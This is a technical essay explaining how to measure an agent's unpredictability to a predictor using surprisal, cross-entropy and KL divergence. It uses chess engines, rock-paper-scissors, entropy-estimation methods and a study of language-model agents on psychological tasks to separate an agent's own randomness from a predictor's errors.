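# Measuring how unpredictable an agent is: surprisal and cross-entropy under a predictor's model

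## Unpredictability as the log-loss of a forecast

Cross-entropy measures how unpredictable an agent is to a particular predictor. The agent might be a chess player, a driver, or a piece of software, and the predictor might be a person or a statistical model. Before the agent acts, the predictor assigns a probability to each available action. The log-loss is a penalty that grows as the probability assigned to the chosen action falls, and the cross-entropy is the average log-loss. These concepts come from the information theory that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. Engineers routinely use them to evaluate language models, but people arguing about whether humans can foresee what a smarter agent will do have mostly not used them.

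### Surer of the result, less sure of the moves

The best-known of those arguments comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced AI. He holds that as an agent becomes smarter than its observer, the observer grows less sure of the agent's next action and more sure of the eventual result. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, names this condition after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell told him that nobody could write it.

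The argument uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. The programmers could not play chess at that level, so they could not predict the program's exact moves, at least not unaided. They gave up this ability by building a program that played better than they did. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the conclusion to domains too complicated for perfect play.

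The programmers still knew that the program selected moves for their tendency to win, and they could bet on the result with some confidence. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) asks what it means to believe Kasparov is a better player than some ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G, when one's own chess is too weak to tell them apart. The observer can only guess that each man will play the best move the observer can see, so the two move forecasts are identical. The belief is instead expressed in how much probability the observer puts on final positions that count as wins for Kasparov. Yudkowsky's everyday example is a ride to the airport in a strange city, where the passenger cannot predict a single turn but would bet heavily on arriving.

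One commenter under that post didn't find this strange. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, the temperature of the room is predictable for months, but the times at which the heating comes on are not, since they depend on the weather and on how many people are in the room. That seems right, and it means that measuring unpredictable steps toward a predictable end does not prove intelligence. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* similarly concedes that a program that searches a part of the problem where humans have trouble looking can surprise people while being worse than they are overall. Conversely, a perfect tic-tac-toe player doesn't surprise anyone who knows the basic strategies, because that person can play perfectly too.

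A reader of the entry on Vinge's Principle objected that anyone with Deep Blue's code could predict its every move by working through the computation with pencil and paper. The reader granted that this would take an absurd amount of time, but the objection shows that "cannot predict" means "cannot predict with the time and tools at hand".

The larger gap is that the argument rules out only exact prediction. A weaker player cannot predict every move with certainty, but might still predict nine moves in ten, or assign 60% probability to the right move each time. Roman Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) presents the argument as a proof by contradiction: a person who could make all of a superintelligence's decisions would be as smart as the superintelligence, which by definition nobody is. The paper also grants that statistical prediction can still be better than random. The argument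 has a quantitative form, in which a gap in playing strength sets a minimum for the predictor's error, but stating it requires a unit for measuring that error.

### Four legal moves

The unit comes from surprisal. If the predictor gave probability $q(a)$ to the action $a$ that the agent then took, the surprisal is

$$s(a) = -\log_2 q(a) \text{ bits.}$$

An action with a forecast probability of 1/2 has a log-loss of 1 bit. The loss is 2 bits at a probability of 1/4, 3 bits at 1/8, and about 6.6 bits at 1%. An action forecast with probability 1 has a log-loss of 0. Using the natural logarithm instead of base 2 changes only the scale, giving the loss in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

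In this example, an agent has four legal moves, A to D. The predictor's forecast, $q$, gives them probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The agent's policy, $p$, meaning its own probabilities for its actions in this situation, has the same values in reverse order: 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2.

| Move | Forecast $q$ | Surprisal if played (bits) | Policy $p$ | $p$ × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 0.125 |
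| B | 1/4 | 2 | 1/8 | 0.250 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 1/4 | 0.750 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 1/2 | 1.500 |

The last column adds up to 2.625 bits. That is the cross-entropy, the surprisal to expect when the policy produces the actions and the forecast sets the penalties:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 q(a).$$

Some of this loss no forecaster could have avoided, because the agent itself picks at random. A predictor who knew the policy and forecast it exactly would still take, on average, the entropy of the policy:

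$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a),$$

which here is 3/8 + 3/8 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.75 bits. This is the agent's own entropy. The rest, 0.875 bits, is the excess loss, the price of having the wrong forecast. In general it equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the forecast from the policy:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} = H(p,q) - H(p).$$

A forecast of 1/4 for every move would have had a log-loss of exactly 2 bits whatever the agent did. This predictor had definite expectations about the agent but did worse than that uniform forecast.

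Perplexity puts the same loss on a more intuitive scale. It is 2 raised to the log-loss in bits, or the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to predict. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), which applies surprisal to language models, credits the measure to Jelinek and colleagues in 1977. With four legal moves, the know-nothing forecast has a perplexity of 4, and a predictor who knew the policy would have a perplexity of about 3.4. The predictor in the example has a perplexity of about 6.2, so this forecast makes the agent as hard to predict as a fair draw from about six moves.

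Outside textbook examples, an observer doesn't know $p$ and has only a record of forecasts and actions. The average surprisal over that record estimates the cross-entropy. Suppose the agent faces the same choice eight times and plays in exact proportion to its policy: A once, B once, C twice and D four times. The surprisals add up to 1 + 2 + 6 + 12 = 21 bits, or 2.625 bits per move. *TRACER* (2026) proves that, for the tokens (words or word fragments) an AI agent writes, the cross-entropy is the sum of intrinsic uncertainty and a KL mismatch, and the average surprisal is an unbiased estimate of that sum. Because it estimates only the sum, an observer can't tell from the 21-bit total that 14 bits came from the agent's randomness and 7 from the predictor's errors.

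### Other things that go by the name of surprise

Log-loss is easily confused with several similar quantities. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) computes one it calls action entropy, the entropy of how often a software agent uses each type of action. The formula does not include a predictor. An agent that cycles through four tools in a fixed order has an action entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four tools, but anyone who has spotted the cycle can forecast its actions with zero loss.

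Yampolskiy proposes to measure unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is different again. As *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) sets out, surprisal tracks how rare an event was, while Bayesian surprise tracks how far it moved the observer's beliefs, as the KL divergence between the beliefs before and after. For somebody who is certain that a coin is fair, every toss carries 1 bit of surprisal and no Bayesian surprise at all, since there is nothing left to learn about the coin. Bayesian surprise may be the better guide to when a predictor should pay attention. As a measure of unpredictability it has the awkward property that a stubborn predictor, who never updates, finds every agent perfectly unsurprising. (A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises*, another post of 2008, also recommends "Bayesian surprise" but defines it as the divergence between a guessed distribution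 and Kasparov's actual one. That is the excess loss under another name.)

The log-loss on moves also leaves out most of what the predictor believes about the result. Arbital illustrates this with RandomBlue, an imaginary player that draws each move at random from the probabilities the predictor would have given for Deep Blue. The forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both players, yet the predictor expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. An unlikely move from Deep Blue probably means that the program found something good that the predictor had missed, while one from RandomBlue means that the random draw picked a move that deserved its low probability. The surprisal is identical in the two cases, so the two halves of Yudkowsky's claim, about moves and about outcomes, need separate measurements.

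### Why the logarithm

The obvious alternative to log-loss is accuracy, the fraction of top guesses that are correct, but it ignores how much probability the predictor gives each option. In the example, the top guess is A, which is right one time in eight, so accuracy does reveal a poor forecast. It doesn't detect overconfidence, however. Suppose an agent turns left 60% of the time and right 40%. A predictor that forecasts 60/40 and one that forecasts 99/1 both have an accuracy of 60%, but their log-losses are 0.97 bits and 2.67 bits, because log-loss penalizes the second predictor for being too sure.

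Log-loss removes that freedom because it is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting the true probabilities and in no other way. The proof takes a line. Since $\ln x \le x-1$, with equality only at $x=1$,

$$\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)} \;\le\; \sum_a p(a)\left(\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}-1\right) \;\le\; 0,$$

where the sums run over the actions the agent might take. The left side is minus the KL divergence (in nats), so the excess loss is never negative, and it vanishes only when $q$ matches $p$ everywhere. A predictor who does not know $p$ can do no better, by their own lights, than to report what they actually believe. *InfoChess* (2026), a study of a chess-like game in which one player tries to infer the position of the other's hidden king, invokes the same property: an observer that trained on nothing but what came into view would still converge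 on the true probabilities of what it was going to see.

Calibration cannot replace the log-loss, because a predictor can be well calibrated and still know little. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 5% chance happen 5% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Arbital points out that a predictor facing Deep Blue with 20 legal moves can guarantee calibration by giving every move 5%. That forecast has a log-loss of 4.32 bits per move, the same as for a predictor who knows nothing about how Deep Blue plays. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* suggested subtracting the forecast's entropy from the surprisal, so that a predictor who is more surprised than they expected to be counts as overconfident. Another replied that if a coin lands heads 99% of the time, a 50/50 forecast passes this test perfectly. The log-loss distinguishes the 50/50 forecast, which averages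 1 bit per toss, from a 99/1 forecast, which averages 0.08 bits.

This flaw doesn't show in the four-move example. The predictor expected 1.75 bits of surprise and got 2.625, and the difference, 0.875, equals the excess loss only because the forecast and the policy use the same four numbers in a different order. For the equal-chances forecast, the commenter's measure gives 0, but the true excess loss is 0.25.

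*Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019), which uses surprisal to compare models that infer what a person is trying to do from their actions, raises a subtler problem. If two actions are equally good, at least one of them must get a probability of 1/2 or less, so a sensible action can still count as surprising. The paper therefore also tries a measure that compares the action taken with the most probable one, and is zero when they are the same. That may be useful for detecting when a model has gone wrong, but it would be a poor way to grade a predictor, because a predictor that gave every action the same probability would always score zero. It is better to leave the surprisal from ties in the total and attribute it to the agent, which is correct if the agent really does choose between the tied actions at random.

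The Brier score is a stronger alternative to log-loss. It sums, over all the options, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. It is also strictly proper, and it ranks the forecasts in the example in the same order as log-loss does. The expected score is 0.66 for a predictor who knows the policy, 0.75 for one who gives every option an equal chance, and 0.97 for one who has the policy backwards. Since both scores favor honest forecasts, the choice between them depends on two other properties.

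The first is that log-loss depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. Two predictors who each gave 0.4 to the move played have the same log-loss, 1.32 bits, however they distributed the remaining 0.6. The Brier score is 0.72 for a predictor who put all of the 0.6 on one other move, and 0.48 for one who spread it evenly over three. It is debatable whether the first predictor deserves the worse score, but computing the Brier score requires the whole forecast, which is inconvenient when there are millions of possible actions. With more than two options, the logarithmic score is, up to scale and a constant, the only strictly proper rule that depends only on the probability of what happened.

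The second is that it adds up. If the predictor forecasts each move in light of the earlier ones, the probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log_2 q(a_1,\dots,a_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log_2 q(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

Move A followed by move D had a joint forecast probability of 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16, so the surprisal of the pair is 4 bits, which is the sum of the separate surprisals of 1 bit and 3 bits. Adding the Brier scores of the moves does not give the Brier score of the game. Because surprisal is never negative, the sum never decreases as the game goes on, so comparisons between games of different lengths use the average per move.

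### Bits as storage and as money

The bits are literal. Someone who wants to record the agent's moves as a string of zeros and ones should give short codes to the moves they expect. The forecast in the example leads to the code 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D, each exactly as long as the move's surprisal. The eight moves from before take 21 binary digits in this code. A clerk who knew the policy would give the one-digit code to D instead, and would need 14. A plain two-digit label for every move takes 16. The excess loss is the storage wasted by a code built for the wrong agent. (Lengths come out whole here because all the probabilities are powers of 1/2; with other numbers the match holds on average over long sequences.)

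The betting version comes from John Kelly, who worked out in 1956 how a gambler should bet to make capital grow fastest over many rounds. His answer is to divide all of the money among the options in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose a bookmaker pays four to one, stake included, on each of the four moves. The predictor stakes half on A, a quarter on B and an eighth each on C and D. The money doubles when the agent plays A, stays the same when it plays B, and halves when it plays C or D. The eight moves produce one doubling and six halvings, so the predictor ends with 1/32 of the original sum. A gambler who staked according to the agent's true policy would have ended with four times the original sum. The ratio between them is 128, or $2^7$, which matches the excess loss of 7 bits over the eight moves. At these odds, the average growth rate, in doublings per move, is 2 minus the cross-entropy,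 so each additional bit of total log-loss halves the bettor's final sum.

The main drawback of log-loss is that a single bad forecast can dominate the average. In the betting picture, a gambler who stakes almost nothing on the move that comes up loses almost everything in that round, however well the earlier rounds went. Suppose a predictor gives 99% to the move played on ninety-nine of a hundred moves, and one in a million to the move played on the last. The ninety-nine good forecasts contribute 1.4 bits in total, and the miss contributes 19.9. The average is 0.21 bits a move, and 93% of it comes from one move. If the predictor had said one in a thousand, which many people would not distinguish from one in a million, the average would have been about 0.11. The Brier score is less sensitive to such a miss because its penalty for one forecast is at most 2. Under log-loss, a forecast of zero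 for something that then happens makes the average infinite, so anyone using it in practice needs a way to handle that case.

The severity is correct for a bettor, but it can mislead someone who wants to know how predictable an agent usually is. A report of the average should probably also list the few largest surprisals.

### What has to be fixed first

A statement such as "this agent has an unpredictability of 2.6 bits" is incomplete in four places.

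- The predictor. The same policy cost 2.625 bits under one forecast, 2 under another and 1.75 under the best possible one. The agent did not change.
- The actions. If the record lumped moves C and D together as a single action, the predictor's forecast for it would be 1/4, and the cross-entropy would fall from 2.625 bits to 1.875. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026), which studies an AI agent that serves users through software tools, settles the matter for its entropy figures by working with 17 actions (16 tool calls and a reply to the user) and not with the many thousands of tokens in which the agent writes them.
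- The situations. A player with only one legal move is perfectly predictable to everybody. If half the positions in the sample were of that kind, the example's average would drop by half.
- The baseline. A loss of 2.625 bits is worse than ignorance with four legal moves, and a respectable forecast with thirty, where equal chances would cost 4.9. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* calls its surprisals "model-subjective", and since entropy also drifts as a conversation gets longer, it reports every quantity relative to an undisturbed run of the same task at the same step.

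## Separating the agent's randomness from the predictor's ignorance

The division of the log-loss into the agent's randomness and the predictor's errors comes from splitting each surprisal in two:

$$-\log_2 q(a) = -\log_2 p(a) + \log_2\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Averaged over the policy, the first term is the policy's own entropy and the second is the excess loss. This holds in each situation, so it also holds on average across situations. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) derives the same identity for forecasters in general and calls the two parts the Bayes risk and the excess risk.

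A predictor can reduce the excess loss by studying more of the agent's games, thinking for longer or using a stronger program. The excess loss divides further into the part that the predictor's model class makes unavoidable and the rest. These methods can't reduce the agent's own entropy, which is the lowest total loss any predictor can reach and so the natural floor for a normalised score. Reducing the entropy requires changing the agent or finding out more about what it is responding to. The argument about Deep Blue's programmers concerns only the excess loss, since it is about what they lacked the skill to work out. An agent that throws dice is also hard to predict, even if it is no smarter than the predictor.

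Machine-learning researchers often use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for a similar division. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) defines the aleatoric part as the expected loss that remains for a learner who knows the true probabilities, and the epistemic part as the loss this knowledge would remove. But the epistemic part is usually an expectation under the learner's own beliefs. A learner who is certain of a false theory therefore has no epistemic uncertainty, but can still have a very large excess loss.

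### Rock-paper-scissors, a chess engine and a person

A fair player of rock-paper-scissors picks each option with probability 1/3. The best possible forecast has a cross-entropy of $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits per round, all of which is the player's own entropy. If a predictor has heard that people favour rock, and so forecasts 1/2 for rock and 1/4 each for paper and scissors, the cross-entropy rises to 1.667 bits, and only the extra 0.082 bits come from the predictor's error.

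A deterministic chess engine is the opposite case, because in any given position it plays one move with probability 1. Its own entropy is therefore zero, and the cross-entropy is $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability the predictor gave that move. A spectator who gave the move a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, all of it excess, since someone running a copy of the engine would have had zero loss.

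If an agent's own entropy is zero, a perfect forecast of its behavior exists, but the predictor may have no way to find it. Some of the literature nevertheless treats low entropy as predictability. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) trains agents to be predictable by rewarding a low entropy rate, the long-run average entropy per step of the states the agent passes through. According to the paper, an agent at the minimum entropy rate repeats the same trajectory, and an observer can predict it without error from past data. This is true of a robot that drives the same route every day. But a chess engine keeps reaching positions that nobody has a record of, so past games don't show what it will play.

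An agent's own randomness is harder to measure when the agent is a person. The policy $p$ describes what an agent would do if it met the same situation repeatedly, but a person remembers the earlier encounters, and an experimenter can't erase that memory. Pooling data from many people doesn't solve this problem, because it counts differences between people as randomness. If 60 people in 100 always turn left and the other 40 always turn right, the pooled choices have an entropy of 0.97 bits, even though each person's own entropy is zero.

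### Equal chances give every agent the same total

In the four-move example, a forecast of equal chances gave a surprisal of 2 bits whatever the agent did. With $m$ legal actions, every action has a surprisal of $\log_2 m$ under such a forecast, so every policy has that cross-entropy. In a position with 30 legal moves, the cross-entropy is 4.91 bits for a world champion, a deterministic engine, and a player who picks moves uniformly at random. For the random player, all 4.91 bits are the player's own entropy. The engine has zero entropy, so its 4.91 bits are all excess loss.

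Yudkowsky asks in *Belief in Intelligence* whether his belief in Kasparov's skill might be "a cleverly masked form of total ignorance". If the observer were that ignorant about moves, they could not learn anything about who was playing from the total log-loss on moves. The totals can differ only if the forecast favours some moves over others, and then they measure how closely each player's moves match the forecast.

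Splitting the loss can distinguish two programs that have the same average surprisal. RandomBlue, the imaginary player that draws its moves from the predictor's forecast for Deep Blue, has no excess loss, because its policy is the forecast. If Deep Blue is deterministic, all of its loss is excess. However, the split doesn't show whether an agent has a purpose. A program that scrambles the position into a pseudo-random number and plays the corresponding move is also deterministic, but it would lose to a beginner.

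### Reading, resampling and bounding

To split a measured cross-entropy into the agent's own entropy and the predictor's excess loss, the observer must estimate the agent's entropy and subtract it from the total. If the estimate is too high, the excess loss comes out too low by the same amount, and vice versa.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and some providers return these numbers on request. These are probabilities of tokens, though, not of actions. *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of language models with people, warns that several strings of text can lead to the same action, and that the probability of an answer after one piece of written reasoning need not be the agent's overall probability of giving that answer. The first problem can make the agent's entropy look too high. A model that writes "e4" half the time and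 "pawn to e4" the other half has an entropy of 1 bit over strings but 0 over moves. The second problem can make the entropy look too low. If a model's reasoning settles on move A half the time and move B the other half, and the model then states its choice with near-certainty, the answer's probability alone suggests almost no entropy, even though the model's entropy over moves is 1 bit.

If the agent's action probabilities are not available, an experimenter can restore the agent to the same situation many times, count its actions, and put the observed frequencies into the entropy formula. This plug-in estimate is too low on average. For example, a single trial always gives an entropy of zero. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves the bias using the concavity of $-x\log x$, which means that chance fluctuations in the frequencies lower the average estimate. With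 $K$ possible actions and $N$ trials, the shortfall is roughly $(K-1)/(2N)$ nats.

For the fair player of rock-paper-scissors, entropy estimates from five trials average 1.23 bits, against a true value of 1.585. Sampling more situations does not reduce this bias. An experimenter who samples a thousand positions five times each gets a precise average of estimates that are all biased downward, and then wrongly attributes the shortfall to the predictor's ignorance.

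The usual remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds back the approximate shortfall. The version in *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) requires a known, finite number of options. With the right number, 3, it raises the average to 1.52 bits. The version in *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) counts only the options observed so far and raises the average to 1.46 bits. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) reviews more elaborate methods, which estimate how much probability belongs to options not yet observed.

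None of these replaces having enough trials. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) shows that the plug-in estimate is reliable in the worst case only if trials far outnumber possible actions. If the two grow in proportion, the worst-case error does not shrink to zero, with or without the Miller–Madow correction. Better estimators need only $n$ trials to be about as accurate as the plug-in is with $n \ln n$, so they do with 1,000 trials what the plug-in does with about 6,900. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) gives an example of a correction failing, although it estimates mutual information, for which the plug-in is biased upward. With plentiful samples, the Miller–Madow correction averaged 0.114 bits, less than the variation between repeat runs. With scarce samples, it averaged 3.7 bits and produced estimates as low as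 −3.2 bits, though mutual information can't be negative.

Seeing an agent repeat the same action doesn't quite establish that it is deterministic. An agent that picks its favourite action 74% of the time has a 5% chance of picking it ten times in a row. If it has only one alternative, its own entropy is about 0.8 bits per choice.

The remaining method also works for people. Any predictor's expected log-loss is an upper bound on the agent's own entropy, because the excess loss is never negative. The best available predictor gives the tightest bound, which overestimates the entropy by that predictor's excess loss. The loss has to be measured on fresh data, since a predictor that has memorised the record can score below the agent's own entropy.

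Cao and colleagues' data show how much the bound can change with the predictor. For each of 25 psychological tasks, they trained a small recurrent neural network (a model that reads a history step by step) on records of people's choices, and tested it on people whose records it had not seen. In one task, people use symbols as cues to predict one of two kinds of weather. Gradient boosting, a standard statistical method, had a log-loss of 0.687 nats on their choices, only slightly better than the 0.693 a coin toss would score. An observer with only that predictor could easily have concluded that people were guessing. The network scored 0.428, so at least 0.26 nats of the apparent randomness came from the first predictor's ignorance. The network did not always do better. In a task where people pay to reveal information before choosing a gamble, it scored 0.668 and gradient boosting scored 0.589.

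For the people in 20 of the tasks, Cao and colleagues also report the network's log-loss minus the entropy of its own forecasts. This "calibration gap" averages −0.002 nats. The commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* suggested the same subtraction, and here too the gap can be zero when the excess loss is not. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example equivalent to an agent that turns left 90% of the time in half of all situations and 10% of the time in the rest, while the predictor always forecasts 50%. The log-loss and the forecast entropy are both 1 bit, so the gap is zero, but only 0.47 bits of the log-loss are the agent's own entropy. The other 0.53 bits are excess loss.

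### Language models under a forecast of human choices

Cao and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how human-like language-model agents are. They turned the 25 tasks into text environments in which an agent acts and sees the consequences. The tasks include the Iowa gambling task, in which players learn which decks of cards pay off, the ultimatum game, in which they accept or reject a proposed division of points, and N-back, in which they judge whether a letter matches the one shown N steps earlier. The agents were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash. The researchers ran each agent with five kinds of memory: none, the full history, the last six steps, the six steps most similar to the current one, and summaries of past events, which the software split at surprising moments.

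Next, the network trained on people forecast each of the agent's actions from the agent's own history up to that point. The score was the average log-probability the network assigned to the agent's actions, which is the log-loss with the sign reversed. The analysis covers 1,690 runs on the 23 tasks in which the agent picks from a list of options.

Memory seemed to make the agents behave more like people. On a scale where 0 is the score for random choice and 1 is the average score for people left out of the network's training data, the agents averaged 0.66 without memory and 0.89 with it. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 1.005 when given its full history.

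But an agent can improve this score just by being less random, without becoming more like a person. To check for this, the researchers resubmitted every saved request and asked for the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. The agents answered without written reasoning, and each action was a single number, which avoids both problems with reading probabilities from text. The researchers rescaled these probabilities to cover only the valid actions, computed the entropy at each step, and subtracted the average entropy from the log-loss to get the KL divergence. They could do this for DeepSeek and Qwen on 20 tasks, covering 180,244 decisions. GPT-5.6 Luna's interface returned no probabilities, so its log-loss of 1.005 can't be split into entropy and KL divergence.

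The averages, in nats per decision, are as follows (rounding puts some sums out by 0.001).

| Memory | DeepSeek log-loss | Own entropy | Excess loss | Qwen log-loss | Own entropy | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.637 | 0.436 | 0.200 | 0.713 | 0.547 | 0.166 |
| Full history | 0.409 | 0.263 | 0.146 | 0.555 | 0.420 | 0.136 |
| Last six steps | 0.478 | 0.286 | 0.192 | 0.596 | 0.448 | 0.148 |
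| Six most similar | 0.493 | 0.253 | 0.241 | 0.619 | 0.432 | 0.186 |
| Event summaries | 0.430 | 0.244 | 0.186 | 0.576 | 0.437 | 0.139 |

When agents could remember their full history, their last six steps or summaries, the drop in their own entropy accounts for 76–95% of the improvement. When they remembered the six most similar steps, the excess loss rose, and the total improved only because the agents had become more repetitive. No change in excess loss compared with the memoryless agents was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers therefore say that memory made the agents more predictable and more compatible with human choices, but they don't call the agents more human-like.

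The network forecasts human choices, so when it is applied to a language model, the excess loss (the KL divergence) measures how far the agent's choices are from those the network predicts for people. The agent's own entropy adds to the total loss and obscures this difference.

Very simple policies show this more clearly. A policy that always repeated the best single action had a log-loss of 0.297 nats, lower than the 0.438 for real people, while one that chose uniformly at random had a log-loss of 1.151. Yet the two policies had almost identical excess losses, at 0.297 and 0.302. In N-back, an agent that always answers "no match" scored better than people did while performing at chance. GPT-5.6 Luna without memory came close to that policy, answering "no match" on 96.3% of trials. Giving it the full history raised its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on matches and on non-matches)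 from 49.7% to 77.5%, but its human-likeness score fell.

The split is only approximate. The researchers estimated the excess loss in two ways, by subtracting the entropy and by using the recovered probabilities of the actions the agents took. If those probabilities are the ones that generated the actions, the two estimates agree on average. They were within 0.05 nats of each other in 18 of 20 tasks for Qwen and 16 of 20 for DeepSeek, whose probabilities came from a different provider's copy of the model. Even differences this small matter because the effects are also small. Full history lowered DeepSeek's excess loss by 0.054 nats on the first estimate and by 0.024 on the second, and the confidence interval for the second includes zero. The split is also approximate because the network has to extrapolate when an agent reaches a history that people rarely produce.

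### Temperature, seeds and hidden cards

The boundary between the two parts moves with the settings of the agent and with what counts as the situation. Sampling temperature is the simplest case. Before a language model draws a token, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A low temperature favours the likeliest option, and at zero the model always takes it. For the policy from the four-move example (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, in some order), the effect in bits is:

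| Temperature | Own entropy | Excess loss, equal-chances forecast | Total | Excess loss, forecast of the $T=1$ policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.81 | 2.00 | 0.18 | 1.36 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the predictor gives every action an equal chance, lowering the agent's temperature moves loss from the agent's entropy to the excess loss without changing the total. With a forecast that was right at $T=1$, lowering the temperature from there reduces the total loss but increases the excess. Cao and colleagues' network showed this second pattern when they had it play the tasks itself. When it sampled actions from its own probabilities, its log-loss was 0.452 nats, with no excess. When it always took its most likely action, the log-loss fell to 0.130 nats, all of it excess.

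A random seed is a subtler case. Software usually draws its "random" numbers from a formula that starts from a seed, and anyone who has the seed and the formula can reproduce every draw. For a rock-paper-scissors program of this kind, the 1.585 bits are own entropy as long as the seed is hidden. If the predictor is shown the seed but can't do the calculation, the loss is still 1.585 bits, and now all of it is excess. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give the general rule. Let $A$ be what the predictor is shown, $B$ a fuller description that includes $A$, and $p_A$ the agent's action probabilities given $A$ alone. Then

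$$\text{expected log-loss} = \mathbb{E}\big[D(p_A\,\|\,q)\big] + I(a;B\mid A) + H(a\mid B).$$

The last term is the entropy of the action given the fuller description. The middle term is a mutual information, the number of bits that the extra information would supply about the action. It belongs to the agent's own entropy if the situation is $A$, and to the excess loss if the situation is $B$. They conclude that "irreducible" uncertainty is relative to what the observer can observe.

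Hidden information works the same way. Suppose a card player always raises with a strong hand and always folds with a weak one, and the two are equally likely. Given only what a spectator who can't see the cards knows, the player's own entropy is 1 bit. Resampling also gives 1 bit if the experimenter deals a new hand each time, but it gives zero if the hand stays the same. The 1-bit figure is the right one for judging the spectator's forecasts, while zero is the right one for deciding whether the player is erratic.

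A chess engine's move can also depend on information that a predictor lacks. In *Deterministic chess algorithm*, a thread on a chess programming forum, Hood asks why an engine chooses different moves in the same position with the same thinking time. According to a reply, a program that searches the same number of positions, with everything else equal, plays the same move, but searching one more position can change it. An engine that plays against the clock searches a slightly different number of positions each time. Some engines also contain deliberate randomness. In *Stockfish randomicity*, amchess found code in Stockfish that adds a random term to each move's score when playing at a weakened level.

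Language models on shared servers have a similar problem. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these models, relays the explanation that their answers vary mainly because server load varies, which changes how many requests the server processes together. Someone who resamples an agent at a quiet hour may therefore measure a lower own entropy than the agent has when people use it at a busy hour.

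## Choosing the predictor

A log-loss depends on the predictor as much as on the agent, so anyone who reports one has to say whose forecasts they scored. They also have to decide whether they want the loss of a particular predictor, such as one grandmaster or one program, or the loss that the best predictor of some kind would have had. That could be the best program that fits on a phone, or the best forecaster with a club player's knowledge of chess.

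A record of forecasts and actions is direct evidence about one particular predictor. The argument about Deep Blue's programmers is that nobody who played chess at their level could have forecast the program's moves exactly. This is a claim about a model class, the set of forecasting rules from which a predictor may choose. Bad forecasts from one programmer would not be enough to establish it, because the cause might have been tiredness or a lack of practice at giving probabilities. One predictor's expected loss is only an upper limit on the expected loss of the best rule in the class.

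### The best forecast in a class

The lowest loss that a class allows has a name. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, call it the predictive V-entropy, where V stands for the class. Each rule $f$ in the class takes a situation $x$ and returns a probability $f[x](a)$ for every action $a$. The V-entropy is

$$H_{\mathcal V}(a\mid x)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[x](a)\big],$$

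the lowest expected log-loss that rules in the class can reach or come arbitrarily close to. If the class contains every possible rule, the V-entropy equals the agent's own entropy. Removing rules from the class can raise the V-entropy but never lower it.

The V-entropy therefore lies between the agent's own entropy and the loss of any predictor in the class, and it divides the excess loss in two. Averaged over situations,

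$$H(p,q)=H(p)+\underbrace{\big[H_{\mathcal V}-H(p)\big]}_{\text{the class cannot express}}+\underbrace{\big[H(p,q)-H_{\mathcal V}\big]}_{\text{the predictor did not learn}}.$$

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's example, in which an agent turns left 90% of the time in half of all situations and 10% of the time in the rest, can illustrate all three terms. Suppose the agent favours left in the mornings and right in the evenings, and the class contains only rules that give the same forecast at all times. The best such rule assigns 50% to each direction and has a log-loss of 1 bit. The agent's own entropy is 0.47 bits, so the other 0.53 bits come from the class's inability to use the time of day. If a predictor is fitted to a short, unrepresentative record and forecasts 70/30, its loss is 1.13 bits, and the extra 0.13 bits come from misestimating how often the agent turns each way. A longer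 record would remove the 0.13 bits, but removing the 0.53 bits requires a rule that uses the time of day.

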